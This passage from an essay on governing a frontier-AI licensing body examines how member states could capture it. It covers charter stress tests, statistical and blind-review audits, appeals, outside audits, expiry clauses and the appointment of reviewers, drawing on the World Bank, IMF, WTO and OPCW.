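5. The board receives a recommendation to approve the model with conditions, and all five members vote for it.

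A has not swayed any votes, and the minutes show a unanimous board. In the table, one rule changes at a time and the rest of the charter stays the same.

| Rule changed | Effect on the application | What A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A may not vote on its own firms | The board approves it by 4 votes to 0 | Everything it did before |
| Members pay fixed dues a year ahead | The director has less reason to soften the refusal | Use the early warning to lobby the director and other members |
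| Examiners on loan may not work on licences | The team agrees on refusal, but takes longer | Hold back its pledge once it hears of the refusal |
| The director must forward the examiners' finding unchanged | The board sees a recommendation to refuse | Look for two more votes, using its pledge and its chips |

Negotiators would probably argue most about the voting rule, but changing only that rule would achieve nothing here because the board never sees the refusal. Forwarding the finding to the board unchanged helps most, since A then has to defeat it in front of the other members. Even then, A needs only two more votes, and B may supply one in return for the same favour later.

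Recusal becomes useful at this point. If neither A nor B can vote, a licence still needs three votes, so A has to persuade all of C, D and E. A rule that fails the test on its own may still be worth combining with another, so designers should test pairs of changes as well as single ones.

One change is seldom enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose A has four routes to a licence, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. Closing one route lowers it only to 88 per cent, closing two to 75 per cent and closing three to 50 per cent. Real routes overlap, since a director who gives in to a funding threat would probably give in to a phone call too. Closing just one could therefore be even less useful.

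The test is seriously limited because its designers can find only the tricks they think of. Former diplomats and industry lobbyists would make good testers. Each member could also hire a team to play A and try to get the licence, much as companies pay hackers to attack their networks.

### Looking for capture in the records

Once the body is running, its own files can show whether some applicants do suspiciously well. Five kinds of record are worth checking every year:

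| Record | Pattern that deserves an inquiry | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Firms from A and B succeed more often | They submit better applications |
| Delays | Newcomers wait longer for similar models | They answer questions slowly |
| Exceptions | Waived or shortened tests go mostly to one state's firms | Those firms build the most unusual models |
| Drafting changes | Findings soften between the examiners' draft and the board's copy | Managers corrected mistakes |
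| Later jobs | Lenient examiners join firms they examined | The firms hire well-known experts |

Drafting changes may be the most revealing, because they show who altered a finding and when. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy they made it to do business. A draft of the ranking's 2018 edition put China 85th, but the published report put it 78th. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, concluded that staff had changed China's data, apparently under pressure from the bank's leadership. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase for which China's support mattered.

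Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the bank's chief executive and by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her own role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The investigators could reconstruct the changes from emails and interviews. A licensing body should keep every draft of a finding so that changes to it can also be traced. The drafts wouldn't record a private conversation, but they would show that the finding changed afterwards.

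#### Testing a gap in approval rates

Suppose that over several years the body approves 18 of 20 licence applications from A and B (90 per cent) and 5 of 10 from elsewhere (50 per cent). With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is. The body refused seven of the 30 applications. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven applications from 30, and only 52,200 of them include two or fewer from A and B. If the refusals were random, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 52,200 ÷ 2,035,800, or p = 0.026. Gaps in the opposite direction don't add to this probability, because even the most extreme of them is more likely than the observed result.

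Many researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, but three things weaken it here:

- One decision matters a great deal. If A and B had won 17 licences instead of 18, p would be 0.08.
- The test assumes that the cases are independent. If four firms made all 20 applications from A and B, one firm's good safety team could explain several approvals.
- An auditor who checks five kinds of record at the 0.05 level has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong, assuming that the checks are independent.

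Small numbers can also hide favouritism. If applicants from elsewhere had won seven of ten licences, the approval rates would be 90 and 70 per cent, but the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.30). An auditor who concluded from this that the body was free of favouritism would be overconfident.

Even a very small p-value can't show why the gap exists. The licensees in A and B have built frontier models before and employ large safety teams, so their applications may be better. A false accusation of capture would also do harm, because a state that wanted to leave the licensing body could cite it, as the United States cited political influence when it left the World Health Organization.

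#### A blind second review

To separate better applications from favouritism, the body could have a second team judge a sample of old files without knowing the applicants, their home states or the original decisions. Suppose the team reviews ten files from A and B and ten from elsewhere:

| Files | Approved originally | Approved blind, if the applications differ in quality | Approved blind, if the body favours A and B |
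|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from A and B | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Ten from elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the gap survives when nobody knows whose file it is, quality is the likelier explanation. If it disappears, the names probably mattered.

Some evidence suggests that names matter in technical reviews. For a 2017 computing conference, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin assigned each paper two reviewers who knew who had written it and two who didn't. Knowing the authors roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer recommended a paper from a leading company.

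Honest reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014 the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26 per cent). At that rate, a blind review of 20 licence files would produce about five disagreements even without bias. The direction of the disagreements therefore matters more than their number, and the auditor should look further if nearly all of them were approvals from A and B that the second team would have refused. One sample of 20 would rarely be conclusive, so the body should repeat the review every year and combine the results.

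Hiding an applicant's identity is hard when there are only a few frontier developers. A tester can often tell from a model's answers who built it, so the second team should work from the written test results. A file might still identify the firm by the size of its data centre or its preferred methods. The team should record its guess at who each applicant is, so that the auditor can check whether the blinding worked.

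A second review also can't find what the firm never disclosed. If a licensee left its worst test results out of the file, both teams would approve the model. Nor can a second review show that the standard is too lenient, because both teams apply the same one. The method detects favouritism between applicants, which is only one form of capture. If the body were equally lenient with every applicant, the only sign would be that models it had licensed kept failing new tests by outsiders.

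### Correcting what the checks find

#### Evaluation after the event

The IMF's board created an Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 to study the organisation's work. The board appoints the office's director for a single six-year term and approves the office's budget. The director can't take a staff job at the IMF afterwards, so he or she has little to gain from pleasing managers.

The office has been willing to criticise the IMF. In 2011 it blamed the IMF's failure to foresee the global financial crisis partly on groupthink and "intellectual capture". In 2016 it examined the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal, in which European governments had a large stake. It reported that staff had prepared many documents outside regular channels, that it couldn't find some records on sensitive matters, and that in some cases it couldn't tell who had made a decision. It recommended procedures to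 reduce political intervention in the IMF's technical work.

These reports came years after the decisions. In 2010 the IMF added an exemption to its rules on very large loans so that it could lend to Greece, and it didn't remove the exemption until January 2016. The office is supposed to stay out of current operations and can't overturn decisions. IMF managers write the plans for carrying out the office's recommendations, and in 2018 an outside panel led by Donald Kaberuka, a former head of the African Development Bank, called for better follow-up. At a licensing body, such an office would be good at finding repeated bias but nearly useless when a dangerous model had to be stopped quickly.

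#### Appeals

An appeal can change a decision while it still matters, but the rules on who can appeal affect which mistakes are corrected. A refused firm has a strong reason to appeal, while the people whom a wrongly approved model might harm may not know that it exists. If only applicants can appeal, the panel will correct mistakes against firms but never those in their favour, and examiners will learn that approving a model is the safer choice. Any member without licensees should therefore be able to appeal against an approval, as should an examiner whom a manager has overruled. To stop rivals from using appeals to delay each other, the panel could reject weak cases within two weeks.

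Members that control appointments to an appeals body can disable it, as happened at the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case, and new appointments require a consensus of WTO members. The United States blocked appointments over several years, partly because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal. A government that loses a trade case can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. This has greatly weakened the rule that trade panels' reports stand unless every member rejects them.

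The remedy also has to arrive in time. José Bustani won his case against dismissal only after the chemical weapons organisation had replaced him. An appeals panel for licences would need the power to suspend an approval while it heard the case.

#### Outside audit

Auditors can check whether the body followed its own rules without deciding whether a model is safe. They would compare drafts, trace who contacted the examiners, and run the yearly tests on approval rates and delays. National audit offices already examine the accounts of many UN bodies. An office from a state without licensees could do the routine work, but it would have to hire specialists for the blind reviews.

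An audit is cheaper than a second licensing process, and its conclusions are harder to dismiss as a difference of scientific opinion. But a captured body can follow every procedure correctly. In the charter test, for example, a financial auditor would find nothing wrong with A's late pledge. The audit therefore needs access to the director's correspondence as well as the accounts, and members should know this before they write.

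#### Expiry and renegotiation

An expiry clause ends an old privilege unless members renew it, so nobody has to gather the votes to abolish it. Intelsat's founders had promised to hold further negotiations, and they used those to reduce the American share. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency are still waiting for their amendment on board seats to take effect.

But expiry also helps those who want no scrutiny. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into chemical attacks in Syria, weeks after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. OPCW members got around the Syrian veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers,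 in a forum where Russia had no veto.

A licensing treaty should therefore let the leading states' privileges expire but make the auditors and the appeals panel permanent. Licences should also expire, for the reasons given earlier. Members could renegotiate votes and dues every ten years or so. If the talks failed, the automatic reweighting of votes would continue, so no member could gain by stalling.

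#### Who appoints the reviewers?

If the board chooses its own reviewers, a captured board can choose people who won't challenge it. In the example body, C, D and E could instead nominate candidates for the audit office and the appeals panel, and a lottery could select from those who meet published qualifications. Reviewers would serve one long term and agree not to work for a licensee for some years afterwards. A and B could each object to a few candidates, which should reassure them without letting them block everyone.

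The treaty should also include a way to fill seats that stay vacant. In international arbitration, an outside official often appoints an arbitrator if one side refuses to. The licensing body could let someone like the president of the International Court of Justice fill any seat that has been vacant for 90 days. This would prevent a single member from shutting down the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

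Reviewers also need the right to start an inquiry. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, set up in 1993, hears complaints from people who say that a bank project has harmed them, but it needs the board's permission to investigate. In the early years the board refused or narrowed several of the panel's requests. In 1999 the board agreed that it would approve the panel's recommendations to investigate and would not first debate the merits of a complaint. A licensing treaty could let reviewers investigate without needing permission.

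The review office should receive a fixed share of the budget. Two per cent would give it $4 million a year, the cost of 16 examiners. That would pay for audits and a modest number of blind reviews, but not for retesting many models.

A captured board can ignore a critical report unless the treaty attaches consequences to it. The reviewers should publish their reports themselves, removing only dangerous details, under rules they control. If they find that improper influence affected a licence, the licence should lapse after 60 days unless a new team of examiners confirms it. The board could stop the lapse only with the support of most of the members that have no licensees.

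Those powers would make the reviewers worth capturing too. A small group with long terms and access to every file would attract the same offers of jobs and information as the examiners. The reviewers' drafts and contacts should therefore go to a national audit office for checking, with a different office taking over every few years. Another lottery could choose the office. If A and its firms refused to obey a finding, the reviewers could not compel them, and the other members would have to resort to trade barriers.
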